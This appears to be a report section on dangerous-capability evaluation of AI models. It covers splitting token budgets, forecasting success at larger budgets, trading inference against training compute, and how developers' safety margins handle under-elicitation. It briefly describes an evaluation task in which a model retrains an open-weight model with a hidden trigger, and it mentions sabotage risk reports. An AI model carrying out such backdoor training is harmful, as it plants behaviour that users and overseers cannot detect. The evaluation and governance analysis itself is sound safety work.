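*When Agents Slow Down* offers a way to find the best split of a token budget between longer runs and more attempts, on tasks where every submission gets a score. It compares solutions with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If all attempts are equally good on average, the best of ten beats one further attempt with those same odds. Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task. An agent should continue a single long run while it is gaining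 faster than that, and start again once it is gaining more slowly.

On a shape-packing problem with 100 million tokens, this rule gave three sessions as the best choice. Three sessions scored 355 points higher than ten short ones and 264 points higher than one long one, which means winning about 82% of comparisons against the long session. Forecasters who extended only the single-run curve would have missed the 264-point gain.

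Continuing one attempt sometimes works better than restarting. In EdgeBench, continuous experience beat independent restarts on tasks the team chose for their rich feedback. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model that refined its answers to programming problems reached about 49% accuracy with 160,000 tokens, compared with 45% for separate attempts. Combining the two methods raised accuracy above where refinement alone had levelled off. A forecast should therefore cover several ways of splitting the budget between refinement and separate attempts.

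### How predictions fail

Most failures come from a change between the tested range and the range of the forecast:

- The model has already solved every task it can, so the curve flattens just after the data end.
- The evaluators mistake impossible tasks for very hard ones, or very hard ones for impossible.
- A longer run needs more rounds of compaction, and the agent loses information that it kept in the shorter runs.
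- A misuser learns from each failure, while the forecast assumes independent attempts.
- All the attempts share a fault, such as a broken tool, so a hundred failures carry little more information than one.
- The evaluators take the slope from an older model. Brown and colleagues found that repeated-sampling curves within a model family had similar slopes, but in McFadyen and colleagues' longer runs newer models generally improved faster once they began to succeed.
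- Two models' curves cross. In CyberGym-E2E, Opus 4.5 did poorly under low spending limits but could achieve the best results with a large enough one.

Uncertainty intervals from a fitted curve usually show only how much the forecast would vary with new samples if the curve were right.

### Testing a forecast on held-out runs

Evaluators can find out how wrong their forecasts tend to be by back-testing, which means predicting results they already have but have set aside. The published back-tests cover very different distances:

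| Source | Data used | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazdan and colleagues | Small samples of attempts | 10 to 1,000 attempts per task | Closer to the truth than earlier methods |
| Jones and colleagues | 900 queries | Worst of 90,000 queries | Within a factor of ten 86% of the time |
| EdgeBench | First 6.5 hours | Hours 6.5 to 12 | Within 1 point, averaged over 134 tasks |

The two forecasts that extend the number of attempts or queries extrapolate to 100 times the tested number or more. The one that extends the length of a run extrapolates to less than twice the tested length. A forecast of hacking ability at ten times the tested length needs a back-test that also extrapolates to ten times the length of the runs it uses.

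Evaluators with a set of finished 50-million-token runs could do this as follows:

1. Cut every run off at 5 million tokens and hide what happened afterwards. (This is fair only if the agent didn't pace itself by the larger cap.)
2. Choose the curve and write down a forecast for 50 million, with an interval, before looking at the hidden part.
3. Compare the forecast with the real result, for the average and for the most hazardous tasks separately.
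4. Repeat this for each model in order of release, using only data from earlier models to choose the method, since the real forecast will also be about a new model.
5. Use the errors to set the interval for the forecast at 500 million.

If past models' true results ranged from 9 points below the forecast to 6 points above it, a forecast of 48% should carry a range of at least 39% to 54%. For a hazard assessment, a method that has usually underestimated success is worse than one that has overestimated it equally often.

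A back-test still can't show that the next tenfold increase will resemble the last one, so evaluators should check a few points directly. In the opening example, 70% of runs fail at 50 million tokens. If the straight-line forecast of 48% success at 500 million tokens is right, about a quarter of those failed runs would succeed by then. Evaluators who have saved the state of the failed runs could pick 20 at random and continue them to 500 million tokens, which would cost about $1,800 at AISI's average price per token. About five should succeed. If none did, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the forecast were right, evaluators could reject the forecast without repeating the whole test.

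## Converting inference compute into training compute

A forecast at an untested budget applies only to the tasks in the test. Some researchers instead express a token shortfall as an amount of training compute, to compare it with other advances in AI. They might estimate, for example, that a model with 25 times the tokens does as well as one trained with ten times the compute. Training compute is a convenient unit because laws already use it. Ord notes that the EU AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with at least $10^{25}$ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), and that California's law sets its threshold at $10^{26}$.

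### Curves of equal performance

A chart can show the trade-off between training and inference compute, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. Each curve joins the combinations that give the same score. For example, a heavily trained model that answers briefly and a less trained one that reasons at length may both score 70%.

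Each curve slopes down from left to right in a roughly straight line through the middle of the chart. At the upper left it becomes almost vertical, because a model with too little training can't reach the score on any inference budget. At the lower right it flattens, because even a very well-trained model needs some computation to produce an answer. According to Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many*, the sloping part often spans only a few orders of magnitude.

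The exchange rate is the steepness of that slope:

$$e = \frac{\log_{10}(\text{inference multiple})}{\log_{10}(\text{training multiple})}.$$

Replacing a tenfold increase in training compute takes ten times the inference compute at a rate of 1 and 100 times at a rate of 2.

The best split between training and inference compute depends on how many tasks someone has. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) describes a developer who plans a model with 13 billion parameters and expects customers to use 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer would give the same quality with 17% less total compute, because each token customers use would take less compute. A misuser with three tasks and a downloaded model has the opposite incentive, because somebody else has already trained the model.

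### Estimates of the exchange rate

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the rate for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns a game by playing against itself, and saved copies at many stages of training. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before each move, so Jones varied inference compute by setting the search size between 1 and 512 positions. On a nine-by-nine board, a player with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the inference compute to play equally well, a rate of 1.18 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of training. This rate held down to a search of one position.

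Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less compute at inference than in training, and was surprised that the two traded off so evenly. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all positions.

Hex is very different from hacking or biology. But the experiment was unusually well controlled, because Jones knew how much compute each network had used in training and ran the same networks at many inference budgets.

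According to Ord's summary, ten times the inference compute can improve a language model's performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute. This is a rate of about 1 to 2 orders of magnitude of inference per order of magnitude of pre-training. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, credits this range to Jones and to work by Villalobos and Atkinson at Epoch AI, so it shouldn't count as evidence separate from theirs.

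Ruiloba Portilla more recently estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform equally well. He combined test results from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. He sorted the results into bands by training compute and by output tokens, then averaged the ten best scores for each pair of bands. He then estimated how many tokens models in each training band needed to score 70% on the science exam GPQA Diamond. Models in one band needed 1.6 million tokens, while those in a band with ten times the training compute needed 111,300.

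Those counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, so they don't give a rate of 1.4. (It is easy to miswrite "14 times" as "1.4 orders of magnitude".) On a test of reasoning about long documents, he found a rate of about 1. The figure of 1.4 is therefore based on one score on one exam, and his own data suggest a lower rate.

More seriously, Ruiloba Portilla compared different models at different budgets, not one model at several budgets. The runs with the most tokens probably come from models trained to reason at length, so some of the apparent benefit of the tokens comes from that training. A model that reaches 70% with little training compute is also likely to be recent, and so built with better methods than an older model of the same size. Both effects would make extra inference look more valuable than it is. He also warns that outsiders can only estimate the training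 compute of most closed models, and that the errors are large enough to affect the rate.

### Converting a 25-fold shortfall

The gap in AISI's illustration, from 2 million tokens to 50 million, is a 25-fold shortfall, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. If $k$ is the inference multiple, the equivalent training multiple is

$$T = k^{1/e} = 25^{1/1.4} \approx 10.$$

With 50 million tokens, the model would do about as well as one trained with ten times the compute would do with 2 million. Other estimates of the rate give different answers:

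| Estimate | Rate | What 25 times the inference is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, low end | 2.0 | 5 times the training |
| Ruiloba Portilla, as stated | 1.4 | 10 times |
| Jones, Hex | 1.18 | 15 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, from his token counts | 1.16 | 16 times |
| Ord, high end | 1.0 | 25 times |

Ord cites an Epoch AI estimate that pre-training compute grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, the shortfall equals between one and two years of growth in training compute.

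The figures in the table use different units. Jones measured inference in computation and Ruiloba Portilla in tokens, and a larger model uses more computation per token. Suppose ten times the training compute produces a model 3.2 times as large, as it would if the developer increased model size and training data equally. On GPQA Diamond, the less trained models would then have used 14.4 times the tokens but only about 4.5 times the computation. At that rate, 25 times the inference computation is worth about 130 times the training compute, if the larger model gets the original amount of inference computation rather than the original number of tokens.

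The true correction may be smaller. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token. Still, anyone who quotes an exchange rate should state what they hold fixed, because evaluators who cap tokens need the rate in tokens.

### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for how efficiently the developer used it. If new methods need only a third of the computation to reach the same performance, a model trained with them on $10^{25}$ FLOP has an effective compute of $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP relative to the old ones. This puts larger training runs and better methods on one scale, and Anthropic has expressed a safety buffer as a sixfold increase in effective compute.

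Forethought extends the idea to inference with a rule of thumb, in which OOM stands for order of magnitude:

$$\text{effective OOMs} = \text{pre-training OOMs} + 0.7 \times \text{inference OOMs}.$$

The 0.7 corresponds to an exchange rate of about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would score $24 + 2.8 = 26.8$, close to the score of a model trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP. It would fall below the EU's threshold while performing like a model well above it. Forethought warns against relying too heavily on the formula, because the benefit of inference depends on the task.

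Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced a related measure for techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as better prompts or access to a web browser. If a model trained with compute $C$ performs as well with the technique as a model trained with $C'$ does without it, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

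They calculated this from results in other papers. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Several of them also used much more inference, so their gains imply an exchange rate:

| Technique | Inference multiple | Compute-equivalent gain | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | 10 | Above 9 | Below 1.05 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | 200 | Above 26 | Below 1.6 |
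| Taking 1,000 times as many samples from AlphaCode | 1,000 | Above 100 | Below 1.5 |
| An agent that searches through possible programs | About 80 | Above 10 | Below 1.9 |

These rates agree fairly well with the later estimates, but only the AlphaCode figure isolates the effect of more inference, because the other techniques also changed the prompt, the scaffold or the model's training. All the models are old, so the table is mainly of historical interest.

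### Where the conversion fails

No single rate applies to every task. Davidson and colleagues also estimated the gain for Minerva, a Google model that was trained further on mathematics and science papers and gave the most common of many answers. The combined gain was 1.2 million on the mathematics test MATH, but 6 on GSM8k, a set of easier word problems. The researchers consider some of these figures implausibly high, and suspect they were wrong to assume that performance rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They also point out that a very large gain can reflect how little extra training helps on that test rather than how powerful the technique is.

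Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two gpt-oss models shows the same unevenness without the problem of different developers and release dates. He compared each model at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens on SciCode, a scientific programming test, while the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents. He concludes that inference replaces training best on harder and longer tasks. The SciCode result suggests to me that the opposite is true as a general rule for hard tasks, because a small model that gains less from extra tokens than the larger one can't use them to catch up.

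The conversion also fails once performance levels off, on the vertical arm of the L. At a rate of 1.4, the 625-fold increase in tokens that McFadyen and colleagues tried on HealthBench should have matched about a 100-fold increase in training compute, but scores barely rose. The point where performance levels off can move as developers improve their methods. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Tillman expects further improvement as models manage their context better and work in larger groups.

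The conversion is meaningless for some tasks. Davidson and colleagues give the example of agents that run code or browse the web. No amount of training would let a model do these things without a scaffold, so there is no equivalent training compute to report.

None of these estimates is based on hazardous tasks. The 1.6 million tokens in Ruiloba Portilla's estimate appear to cover a whole exam, and they are fewer than AISI's lower cap for one attempt at a hacking task. Applying his rate to a network attack at 50 million tokens means assuming that the rate holds for a different kind of task and for far longer runs.

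### When better algorithms drive progress

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. A model can therefore be among the most capable in the world and fall below California's threshold. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

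More efficient training methods make raw FLOP counts a less reliable unit, but they needn't change the exchange rate between inference and training compute. If a new method makes every training run three times as efficient, regardless of size, every curve on the chart moves left by the same distance and keeps its slope. A 25-fold shortfall in tokens is then still equivalent to a tenfold shortfall in training compute, as long as both models use the new method.

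Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many real algorithmic improvements help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026 and would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match it with 2025 methods, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale of $10^{25}$ FLOP, they would be only 2.5 times as efficient. The estimate of effective compute therefore depends on the training scale at which the methods are compared.

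Small-scale measurements may therefore be a poor guide to frontier models. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that between 2019 and 2025 better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. It measured these gains at $10^{19}$ FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem, because it can change how well a model uses extra tokens. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text after pre-training, but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so a unit based on pre-training alone would rate the two models as equal. There is also no clean way to divide o3's advantage between training and inference, because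 reinforcement learning taught it to reason at length, which uses tokens during inference.

Faster algorithmic progress also shortens the time new models need to make up for a token shortfall. The estimate of one to two years included only growth in training compute. If better methods contribute more than extra compute does, the time could be less than half as long.

A developer could measure the rate for its own models on hazardous tasks. It would need several models trained with the same methods and different amounts of compute, each tested at several token budgets. If success rises in a straight line with the logarithm of both, the developer can fit

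$$S = a + \alpha \log_{10} C_{\text{train}} + \beta \log_{10} C_{\text{inf}}, \qquad e = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

In AISI's illustration, ten times the tokens adds 17.9 points, so a rate of 1.4 implies that ten times the training would add 25. If the developer found that it added only 10, the rate would be 0.56, and the 25-fold shortfall would be equivalent to about 320 times the training. Ten times the tokens would still add 17.9 points, and the figure would be alarmingly high only because extra training added so little on those tasks. The developer should therefore publish both slopes along with their ratio.

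## Counting the budget in a safety margin

A developer that knows roughly how far its tests understate a model's ability still has to choose a safety margin, which is how far below a capability threshold it will act. Without a margin, the developer would strengthen its safeguards only when a test showed dangerous ability. By then, misusers with larger inference budgets might already be able to get that ability from the model.

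### What a margin has to cover

Suppose a developer measures ability in effective compute. Let $\theta$ be the capability threshold and $\tau$ the lower measured level at which the developer acts. The margin is

$$m = \frac{\theta}{\tau}.$$

A model that scores just below $\tau$ triggers nothing. If the test understated its ability by a factor of $u$, and ability grows by a factor of $g$ before the next test, its true ability by then can be nearly $\tau \times u \times g$. To keep it below the threshold until the next test, the developer needs

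$$m \ge u \times g.$$

A small inference budget makes $u$ larger. At an exchange rate of 1.4, a test at 2 million tokens understates what someone with a budget of 50 million could do by a factor of about 10. If the developer also lets effective compute grow fourfold between tests, it needs a 40-fold margin.

There are four ways to build a margin or reduce the size needed:

| Method | Errors it covers | Errors it leaves |
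|---|---|---|
| Raise the tested budget | Token shortfalls, up to the new cap | Poor scaffolds, later improvements, budgets above the cap |
| Lower the score that triggers action | Sampling error, weak prompts, moderate token shortfalls | Tasks on which the model scores zero below a certain budget |
| Extend the curve to a misuser's budget | The gap between the evaluators' tokens and the misuser's | Errors in the forecast, better scaffolds, new models |
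| Retest sooner | Falling prices, better scaffolds, further training | Anything the test missed on the day of release |

Raising the tested budget is the most direct method because it doesn't require a forecast or an exchange rate. Lowering the trigger takes less compute, but it can fail completely. If a task needs more tokens than the cap allows, every model scores zero on it, so no trigger above zero can identify the capable ones.

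Retesting sooner works only while the developer can still act on the result. A developer can't recall published weights, so the safety margin at release has to cover every later improvement.

### Counting one shortfall twice

Developers can combine the four methods safely if each covers a different error. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 30% success with 50 million tokens. Its evaluators measure 5% success at 2 million tokens and extend the curve to forecast 30% at 50 million. The forecast meets the threshold, so the developer is right to act.

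Suppose the developer also lowers the trigger from 30% to 5%, because tests at 2 million tokens understate success by 25 points. The forecast already includes those 25 points, so the developer would start safeguards when a model is expected to succeed only 5% of the time with 50 million tokens. If ten times as much training raises success by 25 points, as an exchange rate of 1.4 implies here, the safeguards would start at a tenth of the intended effective compute.

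Sampling error could justify a smaller reduction in the trigger. In 100 independent runs, a model with a true success rate of 30% could score 21% by chance alone, so a trigger of 21% would allow for this error without counting the token shortfall again.

Multiplying several worst cases can also make a margin too wide. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that the budget, the scaffold and later improvements each add no more than a factor of three. Multiplying the three limits gives 27. If the errors were independent and equally likely to fall in either direction on a logarithmic scale, the 95% limit for all three together would be $3^{\sqrt{3}} \approx 6.7$. But poor elicitation nearly always makes a model look weaker, and a rushed test may have both a small budget and a bad scaffold, so the right figure is probably between 6.7 and 27.

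### The numbers in Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic (2023) set numerical values for a budget, a trigger, a retest interval and an overall buffer in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The budget and trigger applied to tests of whether a model could gather resources and survive online without human help. Anthropic left the details of its misuse tests for later work with outside experts.

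The policy listed five example tasks of a kind that would take an expert about 2 to 8 hours. In one, the model had to retrain an open-weight model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday but otherwise behave normally.

Anthropic allowed roughly $1,000 of inference per attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's work at $125 an hour. Evaluators were to raise this amount to account for known improvements they had not yet implemented. For example, if a new technique would halve the cost of a run, they could allow $2,000 to test what the model could do for $1,000 once the technique was in use. They could also stop early if the model was clearly failing, which saves money but could miss a late success.

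This budget was generous by recent standards, at 100 times the average cost of AISI's hacking runs under a cap of 50 million tokens. Ten attempts at each of the five tasks would have cost at most $50,000.

A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Anthropic reasoned that developers could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. The model triggered the next level of safeguards if it passed at least half the tasks, which means three of the five. The chance of triggering them depends on the model's success rate per attempt, which this table assumes is the same on every task:

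| Success rate per attempt | Chance of passing a task | Chance of passing at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

So the test was sensitive, but it would still have missed a model with a 10% success rate about a quarter of the time.

Anthropic committed to retest after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the trigger and the real threshold, larger than the fourfold interval so that training could continue safely during the tests. Anthropic chose the 50% pass mark to create this buffer, but the policy doesn't show how a 50% pass rate corresponds to a sixfold gap. A model that passes half of five tasks could be threefold or thirtyfold below the threshold.

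### How large a budget error the buffer could absorb

If $e$ is the exchange rate, a sixfold buffer in training compute covers an inference budget that is too small by a factor of

$$k = 6^{e}.$$

But the buffer also had to cover growth between tests. After a fourfold increase in effective compute, only a factor of $6/4 = 1.5$ was left. The last column shows the budget error that this remaining factor covers.

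| Exchange rate | Budget error that uses the whole buffer | Budget error covered after fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, one end of Ord's range | 6 times too small | 1.5 times |
| 1.18, Jones on Hex | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4, Ruiloba Portilla | 12 times | 1.8 times |
| 2.0, other end of Ord's range | 36 times | 2.3 times |

At a rate of 1.4, a budget about 12 times too small would use up the whole buffer. The 25-fold gap in AISI's illustration is about twice that. Once growth has used part of the buffer, even a test at 25 million tokens would be too small to cover a misuser with 50 million.

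These worst cases assume that the model had only just missed the trigger at the previous test and then grew by the full fourfold. The $1,000 budget may also have left little shortfall for the margin to absorb, at least on tasks that took an expert a day or less. Still, the sixfold margin was much less protective than it sounds, because most of it was already set aside for growth.

The retest rule also had a weakness. Anthropic gave accuracy at predicting text as an example of how to track effective compute, but a model that learns to make better use of a long run may improve very little on that measure. Only the three-month check would then have caught the change.

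The policy covered the possibility that a test had understated a released model's capabilities. If Anthropic discovered that the model could pass the test after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected the buffer to make full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

### What replaced the numbers

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged that the tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the resulting risk minimal but noted that it might need quantitative predictions in future.

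Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect that month, dropped the sixfold buffer and an elicitation allowance of 1% of training compute. According to the changelog, Anthropic replaced them with requirements to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further progress would affect the results. It kept the fourfold trigger for retesting but extended the interval from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

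Matching adversaries' spending is a better principle than setting a fixed sum, because prices and tasks change. At $125 an hour, eight hours of expert work costs $1,000, but ten weeks costs $50,000. A $1,000 cap would be far too low for the ten-week project if the model needed a budget close to the expert's. But the new principle was much harder for outsiders to check, since Anthropic no longer had to state what it thought adversaries would spend.

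Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, sets no inference budget, numerical buffer or retest based on effective compute. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with separate analyses of models significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

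One cost limit remains, in the threshold for automated AI research, which a model can meet by fully replacing Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times their cost. This makes an inference budget part of the definition of the capability. A model that could do the work at 20 times the staff's cost wouldn't qualify on this criterion. But if prices fell five- to tenfold a year, its cost would fall within the limit in 7 to 10 months, so Anthropic would be unwise to treat it as safely below the threshold for long.

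Without a fixed budget, a model can be tested with less money than the 2023 rate would have allowed. In Anthropic's recent RNA design task, Mythos 5.1 had a budget of $50, whereas the 2023 rate would have allowed $250 to $375 for the two to three hours that human participants had. That rate was never meant for this test, and the model also had a graphics processor, but a published rule would have required Anthropic to explain the difference.

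### Current wording at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI is more specific than Anthropic about elicitation. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to measure the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, using the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It also adapts the test to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights.

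The most capable settings probably include a high reasoning effort, but the framework doesn't specify a token limit, run length or number of attempts. Two teams could both follow it even if one tested with 25 times the other's budget.

OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability and says it takes this uncertainty into account. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the point of testing is to find an upper bound. I think the commentary is right that a release decision needs an upper bound. A lower bound plus a margin can serve as an estimated upper bound, but only if the developer states how large the margin is.

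OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU's code of practice and California's law, mentions "appropriate safety margins". As an example, OpenAI says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

This rule lowers the trigger without giving a number, and its effect depends on how OpenAI interprets a failed test. If OpenAI doesn't treat a failure at a small budget as ruling out a capability, weak testing leads to stronger safeguards, which gives the company a reason to test at higher budgets. If it treats any failure as ruling out the capability, the margin disappears exactly when the budget was too low.

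Google DeepMind builds its margin around early warnings. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, it planned tests with an "alert threshold" to flag when a model might reach one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, before the next round of testing. This margin combines a lower trigger with a retest interval. Google DeepMind also aimed to give models suitable scaffolds, so that the tests would reflect the systems people were likely to build with them.

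In a later update, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it applies safeguards before models reach the critical levels. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), adds Tracked Capability Levels below the critical ones in some domains. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls these an improvement but notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited outside accountability. Earlier alerts give a developer more time to respond, but only if the test's budget is large enough to trigger them.

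### The duty to match misusers in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to at least match the elicitation that relevant misusers could realistically achieve. It mentions adjusting test-time compute (inference compute) as one way to avoid under-elicitation. It also requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation, improvements after the assessment and the possible failure of safeguards.

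The Code doesn't set a figure for the budget or the margin, so a signatory has to decide which misusers are relevant and how much they could spend. Evaluators can't sensibly match a well-funded team's total spending, because they would have to spend that much on every hazard they tested. They can instead match the run length, tools and feedback such a team would have, then forecast the effect of more attempts.

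The duty to match a misuser's budget in testing overlaps with the duty to add a margin for under-elicitation, so a signatory could count the same shortfall twice. If the test matches the misuser's budget, the margin should cover only other possible gains, such as those from a better scaffold that nobody has built yet. If the test uses a smaller budget, the margin also has to cover the missing tokens. Regulators can tell which case applies only if the signatory reports both the tested budget and the misuser's assumed budget.

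### Any multiplier is arbitrary

One objection to a sixfold buffer is that nobody has shown it is better than a fourfold or tenfold one, and Anthropic's experience supports this objection. But a developer that drops the buffer still makes an assumption about the budget error. If it tests at 2 million tokens and acts only when the result reaches the threshold, it assumes that the error is zero.

A developer can base the allowance on its track record instead. The Code lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties that a margin should reflect. For each past model, the developer could compare the model's result at release with the best result anyone got from it later. Suppose the developer does this for eight models and finds that the release tests understated ability by factors of 1.2 to 5. A fivefold allowance would have covered all eight. If the next model resembles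 the earlier ones, there is a one in nine chance that its shortfall will exceed the largest of the eight.

That chance is probably an underestimate, since newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. The developer still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, but others can examine the data and argue for a different figure, which they couldn't do with the number six.

Depending on the exchange rate between tokens and training compute, a sixfold buffer in training compute covers anything from a 6-fold to a 36-fold shortfall in tokens. This range is a good reason not to convert the budget error into training compute unless necessary. Evaluators can instead report the error in tokens, for example by stating that they tested at 50 million tokens and that the assumed misuser has 200 million.

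### Wide margins trigger safeguards too early

Anthropic's 2023 policy supports this objection too. Under that policy, a model that passed the tests for autonomous replication would have automatically triggered stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the abilities it had originally considered didn't require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation. If a model had passed the original tests, Anthropic might have paid for safeguards it later judged unnecessary.

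OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests the opposite. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that preliminary tests over the previous few days could not rule out the "Critical" level. OpenAI immediately tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. According to a later update, it then combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. By 3 September, when OpenAI released the model, its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. Acting on the early doubt gave OpenAI nearly four more weeks to prepare.

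OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, delays to other research and a hold on its largest planned training run. Monitoring used extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Some of this would have happened anyway, because OpenAI was also responding to a security incident involving the company Hugging Face.

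Whether such costs are worth paying depends on how they compare with the harm from acting too late. If unnecessary safeguards cost $C$ and a missed crossing costs $L$, a developer should act when the probability $p$ that the model has crossed satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a missed crossing does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary response, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 2%. This favours wide margins for weapons that could kill thousands of people and narrower ones for lesser harms. It also favours starting with less demanding responses. The developer could first give a model that enters the margin a longer test at a higher budget, and add the most demanding safeguards only if doubt remains. This works for a hosted model, but if the developer plans to publish the weights, the longer test has to come before release.

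### Margins are useless once models pass the thresholds

This is largely true of Astra's hacking ability, because Critical is the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework and there is no higher threshold to stay below.

A model can pass one threshold and remain below others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but places them below High in AI self-improvement, so the safety margin still matters there. The margin also mattered in deciding whether GPT-5.6 Sol was High or Critical in cybersecurity, and OpenAI placed it at High.

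Margins can also become less useful before a model passes a threshold. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, although it judged that Opus 4.6 hadn't. It still published a sabotage risk report on that model, as it had committed to do for more capable models. When tests can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, developers have to rely more on evidence that their safeguards work.

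Tests of safeguards have budgets too. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic expected to need at least "many dozens of hours" of expert attempts to get dangerous help from a protected model on each topic. If experts fail after 60 hours, and each hour is an independent attempt, their failure is compatible with a 95% chance that a similar team would succeed within another 60 hours. A misuser with more time, or with an agent that tries new approaches overnight, could have an even higher chance. The developer therefore needs a margin between the effort its testers spent and the effort a misuser could make, even when everyone agrees that the model is dangerous without its safeguards.
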